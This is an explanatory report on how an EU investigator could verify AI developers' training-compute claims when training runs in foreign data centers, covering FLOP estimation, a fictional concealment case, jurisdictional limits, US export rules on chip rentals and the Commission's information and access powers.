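# Investigating AI training compute in foreign data centers: legal powers and their limits

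## What a compute investigator must prove, and what a border changes

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one basic step such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip does per second. Lawmakers use the total to identify the models whose developers owe the heaviest safety duties. In practice, the developer counts the operations and reports a figure, called its compute claim, and a public authority has to decide whether to believe it.

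An investigator (the authority or an expert acting for it) audits a compute claim by comparing the claimed figure with records of how many chips ran, for how long and how hard. This is tedious but ordinary if all the chips were in the investigator's own country. If some were abroad, the records may belong to a foreign subsidiary or landlord, and the authority cannot get a search warrant that covers them.

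### Why the law counts operations

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for general-purpose AI models (models that can do a wide range of tasks) and stricter rules for those that pose "systemic risk". Training compute partly determines which models fall under the stricter rules. Under the consolidated text of July 2026, published on the European Commission's help site as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the systemic-risk class. Its provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

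*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, gives several reasons for counting training operations when the concern is what a model can do. Models trained with more compute have tended to perform better. A developer can estimate the count before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Compute costs money, so the duties fall on companies that can afford them. An outsider can also, in principle, check the count without seeing the model's code or data, though this is harder when the data center is abroad.

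Training compute is also becoming a worse proxy for capability, because better algorithms extract the same capability from fewer operations and work that takes little compute after the main training phase can add a lot of skill. Erben and colleagues would raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because the present one catches too many older models. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 FLOP and that the Commission had not committed to a change. These are good arguments about where the threshold should be, but they make no difference to an investigator until it changes.

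Even if a developer hides compute to keep a model below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission can still classify the model as a systemic risk on other grounds. But the Commission must first build an argument about the model's capabilities or impact. Above that line, the provider must argue that its model poses no such risk to escape the classification. A developer close to the line therefore has a reason to come in under it.

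Regulators have so far depended on developers to report their own training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compared the EU's rules with the American reporting order of 2023, since revoked, and Britain's voluntary testing scheme. All three relied on self-reported compute, and none included an independent technical way to verify it. Staffing is part of the problem. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission's AI Office can now demand information, and it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, but the answers still come from the developers themselves.

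### Two ways to count the same run

One estimate starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the small chunks of text it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token forward through the model takes about two, and working backward to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models only the active parameters count. The formula omits some work that grows with the length of the text, but the difference is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed one.

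The other estimate starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Peak FLOP/s comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilization is the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice, and it is the least certain number in the formula. For language models it usually falls between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. To use the right peak, the investigator also has to know which number format the run used, because a chip can do about twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one.

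Erben and colleagues recommend asking for both estimates and comparing them. They would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance, while honest figures can differ by up to a factor of two. The comparison takes little effort and is worth making, but it is only useful if at least one input comes from somebody other than the developer. Developers often calculate utilization from the number of tokens processed per second, multiplied by the operations each token needs. When that figure goes into the machine formula, the number of chips, their peak performance and the training time all cancel out. The formula then reduces to 6 × parameters × tokens, which is the other estimate, so the two necessarily agree.

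An investigator who finds a cluster must also show what it was doing, because not all computation counts toward a regulatory threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should count the main training phase, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples, toward the systemic-risk threshold. They may leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score the main model's answers.

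### A fictional case

The following example is invented, and so are its companies. A developer based in China sells a model in the EU. It declares that it trained the model on 4,000 chips at home, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s (close to that of an Nvidia H100 in 16-bit format), for 60 days at 40% utilization. Sixty days is 5.184 million seconds, so:

4,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 5,184,000 ≈ 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP

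That is under the threshold, but the developer has left out another 2,000 chips of the same kind. Its subsidiary in Singapore rented them in Malaysia from an operator headquartered in the United States, and used them for the same run over the same 60 days at the same utilization. These chips add about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the true total to about 1.24 × 10^25 and puts the model in the systemic-risk class.

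A regulator in Brussels might not catch this from the file alone. Suppose that the model has 150 billion active parameters and trained on 13.8 trillion tokens. The model formula then gives 1.24 × 10^25, about one and a half times the declared figure. Honest estimates can differ by that much. The developer could close the gap by claiming 60% utilization at home, which is high but possible, but that would also put its own total over the threshold. A more careful developer would report 9.2 trillion tokens. Both formulas would then give 8.3 × 10^24, and the file would show no discrepancy.

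The Commission's tolerance for error does not excuse the omission. Its guidelines accept an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Here, 30% is about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, much less than the omitted compute.

If the declared home figure is accepted, the investigator needs to prove only another 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to reach the threshold, or about 41% of what the Malaysian chips did. Rental bills for the whole period would total 2.88 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). The total then passes 10^25 FLOP if the rented chips averaged more than about 16% utilization, which is below the normal range, so the investigator needs little evidence of how heavily the chips were used. The developer's better defense is that the chips were used for something else, such as safety tests or failed experiments.

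### Which records would settle it, and where they are

A compute investigator relies mainly on four kinds of record, including scheduler logs, training configuration files and logs of the training run. A scheduler is the software that assigns jobs to machines, and its logs record which chips ran which job and when. The configuration files set the model's size, data and number format, and the run logs are usually stored with them.

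| Record | What it tests | Where it is normally kept | In the fictional case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler logs | Number of chips, running time, which job they served | With whoever administers the cluster, often the tenant if the cluster is rented | Developer in China; Singapore subsidiary for the rented chips |
| Chip-hours billed | Chips multiplied by time | Operator's billing system; customer's invoices and accounts | US-headquartered operator; Singapore subsidiary |
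| Power data | Whether the machines were busy, and when | Meters at the facility; the electricity supplier | Malaysia, and China for the home cluster |
| Training configuration and run logs | Parameters, tokens, number format, utilization | Developer's code and experiment storage | China, perhaps with copies in Singapore |

The billing record is the most attractive of these, because the operator made it for its own reasons and has little cause to falsify it. Ansari rates such data as usable today because cloud companies already log chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw to run their business. But one operator's bills don't cover chips that the customer owns or rents elsewhere, and if the Chinese developer owns its home cluster, nobody bills for those 4,000 chips. Erben and colleagues add that an operator's general usage data gives only an upper limit on the size of a training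 run, since a customer can use rented chips for other work. They also warn that the records are not independent when the operator and the developer belong to the same company.

Power data is harder to fake but much less specific. A training run draws high power steadily for weeks, but so does a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study that measures how often power-based detection mistakes other work for AI training. In the fictional case, meter readings could refute a claim that the Malaysian chips stood idle, but not a claim that they were running experiments.

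To tie particular chips to a particular model, the investigator needs the scheduler logs or the training configuration. The developer and its affiliate (a company under the same ownership, here the Singapore subsidiary) control these records. The best evidence is therefore what the developer controls most, which makes any audit awkward from the start. Outside estimates, such as those based on the model's performance, can raise suspicion but cannot show that 2,000 chips were in Malaysia.

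None of the original records in this case has to be in the EU. That would not be unusual, since around 75% of data centers are outside Europe, according to the estimate that Erben and colleagues use.

### Making rules abroad and acting abroad

Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's power to make rules for conduct, and it can extend well beyond the state's borders. The EU would rely on it to attach legal consequences to training that happened in China and Malaysia. Enforcement jurisdiction is the separate power to carry out official acts such as searches, and it normally stops at the border unless the other state consents. The EU would need it to send officials to Malaysia to investigate the training, or to force somebody there to open a server.

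States need a recognized basis for regulating conduct abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, apply the usual principles to data centers. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens on its soil, so Malaysia can make rules for the rented cluster it hosts, and China for the cluster at home. Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its people and companies even when they act elsewhere. That gives China a claim over the developer, Singapore a claim over the subsidiary, and the United States a claim over the operator of a data center across the Pacific. Richardson and colleagues call these links jurisdictional hooks.

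The effects principle covers conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. Richardson and colleagues treat it as part of the territorial principle; other lawyers list it separately, partly because states disagree about how far it goes. The EU could rely on it if a model trained in Asia caused harm in Europe. It barely needs the principle for the compute threshold, because the AI Act applies to a provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established, and the sale takes place in the EU. The training run matters as a fact about the product, much as an imported car's emissions matter to the authority that approves it for sale. This gives the EU a fairly comfortable basis for making the rule, but it doesn't authorize officials to visit the data center abroad.

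The classic authority on that limit is the *Lotus* case. In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish authorities arrested the French officer who had been on watch, and a Turkish court convicted him. France objected that Turkey had no right to try a Frenchman for something he did aboard a French ship in international waters. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, split six to six and ruled for Turkey on its president's casting vote.

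Two of the court's holdings matter for data centers. The first is that a state acting within its own territory has wide freedom to apply its laws to events abroad, unless international law forbids it. Lawyers have disputed this view ever since, and later treaties reversed the result for ship collisions. The second is that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless a treaty or custom permits it. This holding, the Lotus rule on enforcement, remains widely accepted. Turkey could try the officer because he had come to Turkey, but the judgment would not have let Turkish police board a ship in Marseille to arrest him.

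In the fictional case, EU inspectors may not use a European warrant to enter the Malaysian data center, copy its logs or compel its engineers to answer questions unless Malaysia agrees. They may read public company registers from Brussels and fine the developer over its sales in Europe. The hard case is when Brussels sends a company a letter ordering it to produce records stored in Malaysia or face a fine that the EU would collect at home. No official enters Malaysia, but the order takes effect there. Some governments accept such orders more readily from their own authorities than from foreign ones. Richardson and colleagues note that the United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

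Richardson and colleagues distinguish a claim of jurisdiction from actual control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. The most useful document here is probably the operator's bill to the Singapore subsidiary. The United States can claim jurisdiction over the company that issued it, Malaysia over the place where the chips ran, and Singapore over the customer that paid. The EU is the only one of the four whose threshold is at stake, but it has no obvious basis for claiming jurisdiction over the operator unless the operator also does business in Europe.

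## Tracing who owns, runs and rents the foreign cluster

A large training run abroad can involve half a dozen companies in four or five countries. Each keeps different records and answers to a different government. Before sending anyone a demand, the investigator should therefore list every company connected with the run, its home state (where it is incorporated or headquartered), the assets an authority could reach if the company refused to cooperate, and the records it probably keeps.

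### The map of parties

The developer designs the training run and ends up with the model, but an affiliate may sign the contract for the machines. The data-center operator runs the facility or sells computing services from it, but a property company may own the building and a leasing company may own the chips. Sometimes a reseller rents a block of chips from the operator and rents it out in smaller pieces.

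In the fictional case, suppose that the American operator owns its chips, leases its building from a Malaysian property company and rents directly to the Singapore subsidiary. The list then looks like this:

| Party | Home state | Assets within somebody's reach | Records it probably holds | Route for Brussels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | China | Sales in the EU | Training configuration, run logs, scheduler logs for the home cluster | Direct demand, backed by fines on EU sales |
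| Contracting affiliate | Singapore | Bank accounts and rental deposit in Singapore | Rental contract, invoices, scheduler logs for the rented chips | Demand through the developer; help from Singapore |
| Reseller | None in this case | None | None (elsewhere, perhaps the only record of who used which chips) | None |
| Data-center operator | United States | Its American business; any offices or customers in Europe | Chip-hours billed, chip types, power draw | Voluntary request; help from the United States |
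| Chip owner | United States (the operator again) | The chips, in Malaysia | Purchase records, serial numbers | Same as for the operator; export-control officials |
| Building owner | Malaysia | Land and building | Lease, meter readings, visitor logs | Help from Malaysia |

The developer is the only company in this table over which the EU has real leverage, because it wants to keep selling in Europe. The EU has no leverage over the operator unless the operator also does business in Europe, so it is worth checking whether the operator has a European subsidiary or large European customers.

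Changing one row can open or close a route. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, says that Nscale, a British company, will give the Chinese technology group Tencent access to 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia. If Nscale were the operator in the fictional case, Britain would have the claim over it that the United States has now. Hess's *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (2026) says that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI has been looking for chips to rent in Europe. Moving the fictional cluster's chips to an EU country would matter even more than changing the operator, because European authorities could then reach the machines and the operator's staff without asking a foreign government.

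The list should include the host state (the country where the data center stands) even if none of the companies comes from there, because its government may be able to compel companies to disclose data (Brookings, *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, 2026). The paper also separates ownership from operational control, and an investigator should too. The operator may not know which jobs ran if the Singapore subsidiary rents bare machines and installs its own scheduler, but it may have a full job history if the subsidiary buys a managed service. The rental contract should show which arrangement was used, so it is one of the first documents to ask for.

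Journalists have shown that an outsider can fill in some of this list from public records. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) recounts how Reuters reporters used Singapore business filings to show that Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary, had financed a Malaysian company called Speedmatrix. Speedmatrix has links to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny over Chinese customers' access to restricted chips. The filings establish a financial relationship, but a loan doesn't prove that Alibaba used any chips or trained a model on them.

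### Who operates data centers outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues catalogued 775 data-center projects in 123 countries. Their catalogue can provide rough odds on who operates a cluster known only to be outside the United States. In mid-2024 they used the AI search tool Perplexity to check whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects" such as data centers or supercomputers. They searched by hand where this turned up nothing clear, and reviewed every entry manually. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the facility or provided cloud services there.

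Most projects do not publish how many chips they have, so Richardson and colleagues used investment value as a stand-in for computing power. Counting projects alone would give a ministry's small server hall the same weight as a billion-dollar campus. The method assumes that a project that costs twice as much has about twice the compute. Bulk discounts and differences in construction wages make that inexact, but it is better than treating all sites as equal. The results, rounded, were:

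| Operator | Projects | Investment | AI projects | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Company from the host state (other than China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run relatively few of the projects, but those are large. Their share of investment rises to about 75% when only projects with a known operator are counted. Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could claim jurisdiction over some 76% of the world's computing capacity. They start from an outside estimate that 54% of capacity is on American soil and add 48% of the remaining 46%. The 48% is the American companies' share of investment, not capacity, and they present the total as a first approximation.

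The bottom row shows that a research team working from public sources could not name an operator for more than half of the projects. Some of these were planned sites that may not have had an operator yet. Even so, a public search will often fail to identify the operator, and the investigator will then have to get the name from the developer, the host state or the company that sold the chips.

The data are also old. Collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, and Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* describes Chinese internet companies building data centers in Southeast Asia over the two years before December 2026. Richardson and colleagues say that they probably undercount Chinese operators because public information is scarce. Their search wording may have made this worse, since asking about "sovereign" projects seems likely to favor government-backed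 schemes over commercial data centers full of rented chips. The 0% figure for Chinese-operated AI investment is therefore weak evidence that Chinese-operated sites are rare today.

The dataset also tracks operators, owners, funders and hardware suppliers, but not tenants. A site run by an American company for a Chinese developer, as in the fictional case, would therefore appear as American. Investigators who know the operator's nationality still have to find out who rents the site.

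Having a legal basis for jurisdiction also doesn't give a government control over a foreign data center. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate its claims with host states. The operator may also lack the records investigators need. Their list of American operators includes both Equinix, which mainly rents out space and power for customers' own machines, and Amazon Web Services, which rents out the machines. Equinix could supply meter readings, but only a company like Amazon could supply a bill for chip-hours.

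### How Chinese developers rent chips abroad

One reported deal resembles the fictional case. According to 3DTested, a technology site summarizing a Wall Street Journal investigation, the Indonesian telecom company Indosat bought 32 server racks from the supplier Aivres for about $100 million. Each rack held 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, for a total of 2,304. Before Indosat bought anything, Aivres had reportedly found the customer, INF Tech, a Chinese startup whose founder also heads an AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai.

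This cluster is small by the standards of American AI companies. But Nvidia rates each of these chips at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so at 40% utilization the cluster could do roughly 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 60 days. A developer could cross the EU threshold on those racks alone, without using any chips in China. The deal is also a reason to add the hardware seller to the list of parties, because Aivres apparently knew who would use the machines before the operator did. Nvidia may have relevant information too, since it said in a statement quoted in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance* that its own staff vet every cloud partner before the partner receives Nvidia products.

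Larger Chinese companies do the same on a bigger scale. Tom's Hardware reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training new models in foreign-owned data centers abroad. Nscale, the British company in the Tencent deal, has leases worth about $3 billion with Chinese customers, including ByteDance. Chinese firms dominate Southeast Asia's market for rented AI computing, according to the economist Garcia Herrero (2026) in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*.

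The best available count comes from a New York Times analysis of 85 large data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, summarized in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026). The analysis found that companies with partial Chinese ownership or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of them. American investors had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies with ties to China that build, supply or run data centers in the region. The 29 include both sites whose builders have Chinese shareholders and sites where Chinese tenants use the chips. Shareholders and tenants belong in different rows of the investigator's list, because only a tenant might be training a model at the site.

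In November 2026, some Chinese companies contacted overseas operators to reserve Nvidia capacity because they expected tighter American rules, AsiaOne reported. A major Chinese cloud provider discussed doing so, and smaller AI labs considered approaching large providers in Southeast Asia. Nvidia, meanwhile, was imposing a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers on its cloud partners, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Such a quota gives operators a reason to record each customer's nationality, but also gives some customers a reason to disguise it.

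### Lawful renting and alleged smuggling

For most of this period, renting advanced Nvidia chips abroad was a lawful way for Chinese companies to get around US restrictions on exporting them to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was outside its export rules, and it repeated this in 2014. Wiley Rein, a law firm, explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that data centers could therefore give remote access to customers in countries where shipping the chips would have needed a license. Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the agency was still working out how Chinese companies were getting this access.

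The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed the law on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center worldwide if it knows that the site will provide significant computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An operator that takes on such a customer after its chips arrive also needs a license. Operators already serving these customers have until 17 February 2027 to get one. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

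"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the format it uses. A chip from the fictional case scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so 750 of them reach the limit. The 2,000 rented chips together score 32 million. Since the Singapore subsidiary's ultimate parent is Chinese, the operator would now need a license to continue the rental.

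Morrison Foerster adds that the agency's claims about the legal status of rentals before the rule are contestable. Calling the earlier deals lawful therefore follows the agency's 2009 and 2014 opinions, which it now seems less inclined to support.

Smuggling is a separate accusation, that chips physically enter China without a license. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people with conspiring to divert servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. They say the company bought about $2.5 billion of servers and that a substantial portion went to China. According to AsiaOne, no court has convicted the defendants. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) retells another allegation, that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built a model with thousands of chips that smugglers had dismantled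 abroad and brought into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called it far-fetched.

Renting and smuggling can also overlap. Stan (2026) reports in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* that Bloomberg obtained documents in which Moonshot AI agreed to rent 32 servers with banned Nvidia B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are genuine, the rental contract would not make the chips' presence in China lawful. China Money Network also reports a White House adviser's statement that Moonshot had gained access to advanced chips in Thailand, but that statement did not by itself describe a violation under the rules of that summer.

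Whether chips were rented lawfully or smuggled affects the evidence but not the arithmetic, since both do the same number of operations. Lawful renting leaves contracts and bills with a company that has no reason to hide them. With smuggled chips, the missing compute may be in China, where no foreign operator bills for it, and anyone who admits to it risks prosecution. The November rule will probably make some customers easier to trace and others harder. License applications will put some customers' ownership on file in Washington, while companies that can't get a license will have a new reason to conceal who their customers are.

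### Where the trail breaks

A shell company has a registration and a bank account but little or no business of its own. In the fictional case the subsidiary openly belongs to the developer, so a company register is enough to connect them. A more careful developer could have a friendly businessman set up the Singapore company, then pay the company's rent through a service contract. The developer would own no shares in it, so the register would show no parent in China. Singapore requires companies to record who controls them, but only public agencies can see those records, so the Commission would need Singapore's help. Without it, the Commission would need other evidence of a link, such as a payment from the developer, a guarantee of the rent or a login by one of the developer's engineers.

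The American agency rightly tells data centers and chip exporters to look for "direct or indirect ownership or control" when they check customers. But the license requirement depends on where a customer's headquarters or ultimate parent is and on what the supplier knows, and a shell company with no formal parent is designed to defeat that test.

Resellers make it hard to trace who used the chips, even when everyone is honest. Suppose a reseller rents 6,000 chips from the American operator for 60 days and sublets 2,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary. The operator's bill lists 8.64 million chip-hours under the reseller's name. At 40% utilization, those hours represent about 1.24 × 10^25 FLOP, three times what the developer used in Malaysia. The operator can truthfully say it has never heard of the developer. Only the reseller can divide the total among its customers, and one of those customers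 may be another reseller.

Decentralized rental services offer chips from many separate owners. Zuhair's *Chinese Engineers Reportedly Accessing NVIDIA's High-End AI Chips* described engineers in China using such services during the Biden administration. Rules that make cloud companies identify their customers would help trace who rents the chips, if they covered the last seller in the chain.

Developers can also split a run across sites. The easier way is to use the sites in turn, for example by training for a month in Malaysia, then copying the model's parameters to a data center in Indonesia and continuing there. Several sites can instead train the same model at once, but this is technically harder because they must keep exchanging updates. Either way, the operations at every site count toward a compute claim.

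Suppose the fictional developer spreads its 2,000 rented chips evenly over four unrelated operators. Each site contributes about 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP. The investigator has to prove 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP on top of the declared home figure, and so needs to find any two of the four sites. Each operator sees an unremarkable customer with 500 chips, which score 8 million on the American measure, under the limit of 12 million.

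The American rule tries to address this by adding up computing power across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. That description fits one company's campus network well. It fits much less clearly when four competitors own the facilities and share only a tenant, and it may not cover a training run that moves from one site to the next.

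None of the four operators in this arrangement could calculate the training run's total compute, even if it wanted to help. The developer could, and so could whoever pays the rent, since the Singapore subsidiary's accounts would show payments to all four.

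## Demanding compute records from the developer

In the fictional case, the European Commission sends its first formal demand to the Chinese developer, the only company over which it has real leverage. Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer for documents, answers and access to the model, and fine it for refusing or lying. These powers work poorly for investigating a rented cluster that finished the training run months ago and now serves another customer.

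### Who has to answer

The Act reaches developers without a European office through Article 2, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the latest amendments. Free releases on the EU market count, as sales do, if they are part of a commercial activity. According to EUbusiness, models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so this section assumes that the fictional developer released its model in 2026.

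Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it releases the model there. The representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years and gives it to the AI Office on a reasoned request. The AI Office may write to the representative instead of the provider, so it doesn't have to deliver letters abroad, for example in China. A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why, which would give the Office a very good reason to open an investigation.

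But the representative is often an outside firm. Mätzler, for example, is a partner in a firm that represents model providers. Such a firm holds whatever documents its client sent and has probably never seen a scheduler log. The fines for model providers also do not apply to their representatives.

Article 54 also has an exemption that complicates compute investigations. A provider needs no representative if it releases the model under a free and open-source license and publishes the parameters, the architecture and information on usage, unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 53 exempts the same models from the duty to keep technical documentation. Whether a model poses systemic risk depends partly on its training compute, so a developer that understates its compute can also claim that it owes the Commission neither a representative nor technical documentation. The investigator would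 first have to establish the compute total without the documents meant to record it.

If the exemption does not apply, Annex XI requires the file to include the computing resources used for training (for example, the number of floating-point operations), the training time, "other relevant details" of the training, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The energy figure could help check the compute figure, but not if the provider estimated it from the compute, which it may do when it does not know its energy use. The two figures would then agree even if both were wrong.

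Annex XI does not require developers to state where the training took place or who owned the chips. The fictional developer could therefore write an entry under every heading without mentioning Malaysia.

### Asking for documents and answers

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider for the documentation or for "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. Scheduler logs and rental bills are not part of the Annex XI file, so a request for them has to rely on the "additional information" provision. The Commission can argue that it needs these records because the provider must notify it if a model passes 10^25 FLOP, and nobody can tell whether a model did without records of the training. The developer could still object to handing over a year of logs from every machine it owns, so a narrower request is safer.

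The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, specify the information required, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. In the fictional case, the investigator could ask for:

- every site that did any work toward the model, with the data-center operator and the company that signed the contract
- the type and number of chips at each site, the dates, and the chip-hours logged or billed
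- the active parameters, training tokens and number format, with the configuration files for the main run
- scheduler extracts for the 60 days of that run
- a signed statement that no other machines, whoever owned or rented them, contributed to the training

The request is worth sending even though a developer that deliberately left Malaysia out of its file will probably leave it out of the answer too. An omission from the file could result from a misunderstanding of what counts as training compute, but a signed statement that no other site took part is either true or false. If a bill from the Malaysian operator later shows that the statement was false, the Commission can fine the developer for it without proving that the model passed the threshold. Proof that just 200 rented chips were used in the run would be enough, even though they would add only about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, far too little to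 change the model's classification.

The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough (*The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). But an AI Office official said in March 2026 that larger providers had been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

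Dialogue makes sense for questions about safety methods, where the company wants to explain itself. It is riskier when the investigator suspects a hidden cluster, because the developer learns what the Commission is looking for. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 provides for an order to preserve records. Logs are easy to delete, and a tenant that gives up its rented machines may have an innocent reason to wipe them. An investigator who suspects a hidden cluster should skip the optional dialogue and send the request.

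### Getting access to the model and its machines

The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The Office may do this to assess compliance when the Article 91 information is insufficient, or to investigate the systemic risks of a model already in the systemic-risk class. The fictional model is officially below the threshold, so only the compliance ground is available. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model) or by other technical means, including the source code.

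Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 2026, this access may include the source code, the model's weights (its parameters), and "the infrastructure used for hosting" the model. It may also include every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

With the weights, an expert can verify one of the two inputs to the model formula by counting the 150 billion active parameters. A model of that size reaches 10^25 FLOP at about 11.1 trillion training tokens. But the weights do not contain a token count, so they would not reveal that the careful version of the fictional developer declared 9.2 trillion tokens and used 13.8 trillion. The source code might be more helpful, because training software usually has to be configured with the number of chips. A launch script written for 6,000 chips would be hard to explain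 if the developer had declared 4,000, although the developer could edit the script before handing it over.

"Hosting" probably does not cover the cluster that trained the model. A machine hosts a model while it stores or runs it, and the Malaysian chips stopped doing both when the subsidiary wiped them and ended the rental. Article 92 is also about access to a model, and a cluster that once trained the model is not part of it. If the developer had kept the same chips to serve the finished model to customers, they would be hosting infrastructure and might still contain old training logs. Malaysia might still object to EU officials working remotely on a machine on its soil.

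The investigator has a better argument if it asks for the same access that the developer's employees have. If an engineer in China can open the folder that holds the run logs, the Commission can ask to open it too. The logs are clearly relevant because the evaluation would assess compliance, which depends on the compute total.

The industry will contest this reading. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), a technology trade association's response to the draft regulation, argued that infrastructure and employee-level access went well beyond Article 92 and should be a last resort. The Commission kept both in the final text. CCIA Europe is right that an implementing regulation cannot create powers that the Act does not grant. But Article 92's phrase "further appropriate technical means" is broad, and a court could reasonably read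 it to cover a login to the developer's own storage, though it would be much harder to read it to cover servers owned by a company that once rented them to the developer.

### Inspections and third parties

The amended AI Act allows on-site inspections for AI systems, but the compute threshold applies to models. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built on it, such as a chatbot. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added Article 75a, which lets AI Office officials enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They may also order a company to keep data and documents, a power missing from Articles 91 and 92.

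The European Commission's *Article 75* limits this regime mainly to systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, and to systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model. If the fictional developer sells its own chatbot in Europe, the chatbot probably qualifies. But officials may enter only premises "located in the Union", so they could not enter the Malaysian data center. If the developer had a sales office in Amsterdam, they could search it for a rental invoice or an email about the cluster.

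Using an inspection of the chatbot to investigate the model's compute would also be legally risky. Information from an Article 75a inspection may be used for any purpose under the AI Act, which seems to include the rules on models. But the inspection needs a genuine link to the AI Office's supervision of the chatbot, and the developer would argue that the link was a pretext. In November 2026 the Commission was also still consulting on draft rules for proceedings under this regime. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* comments on that draft.

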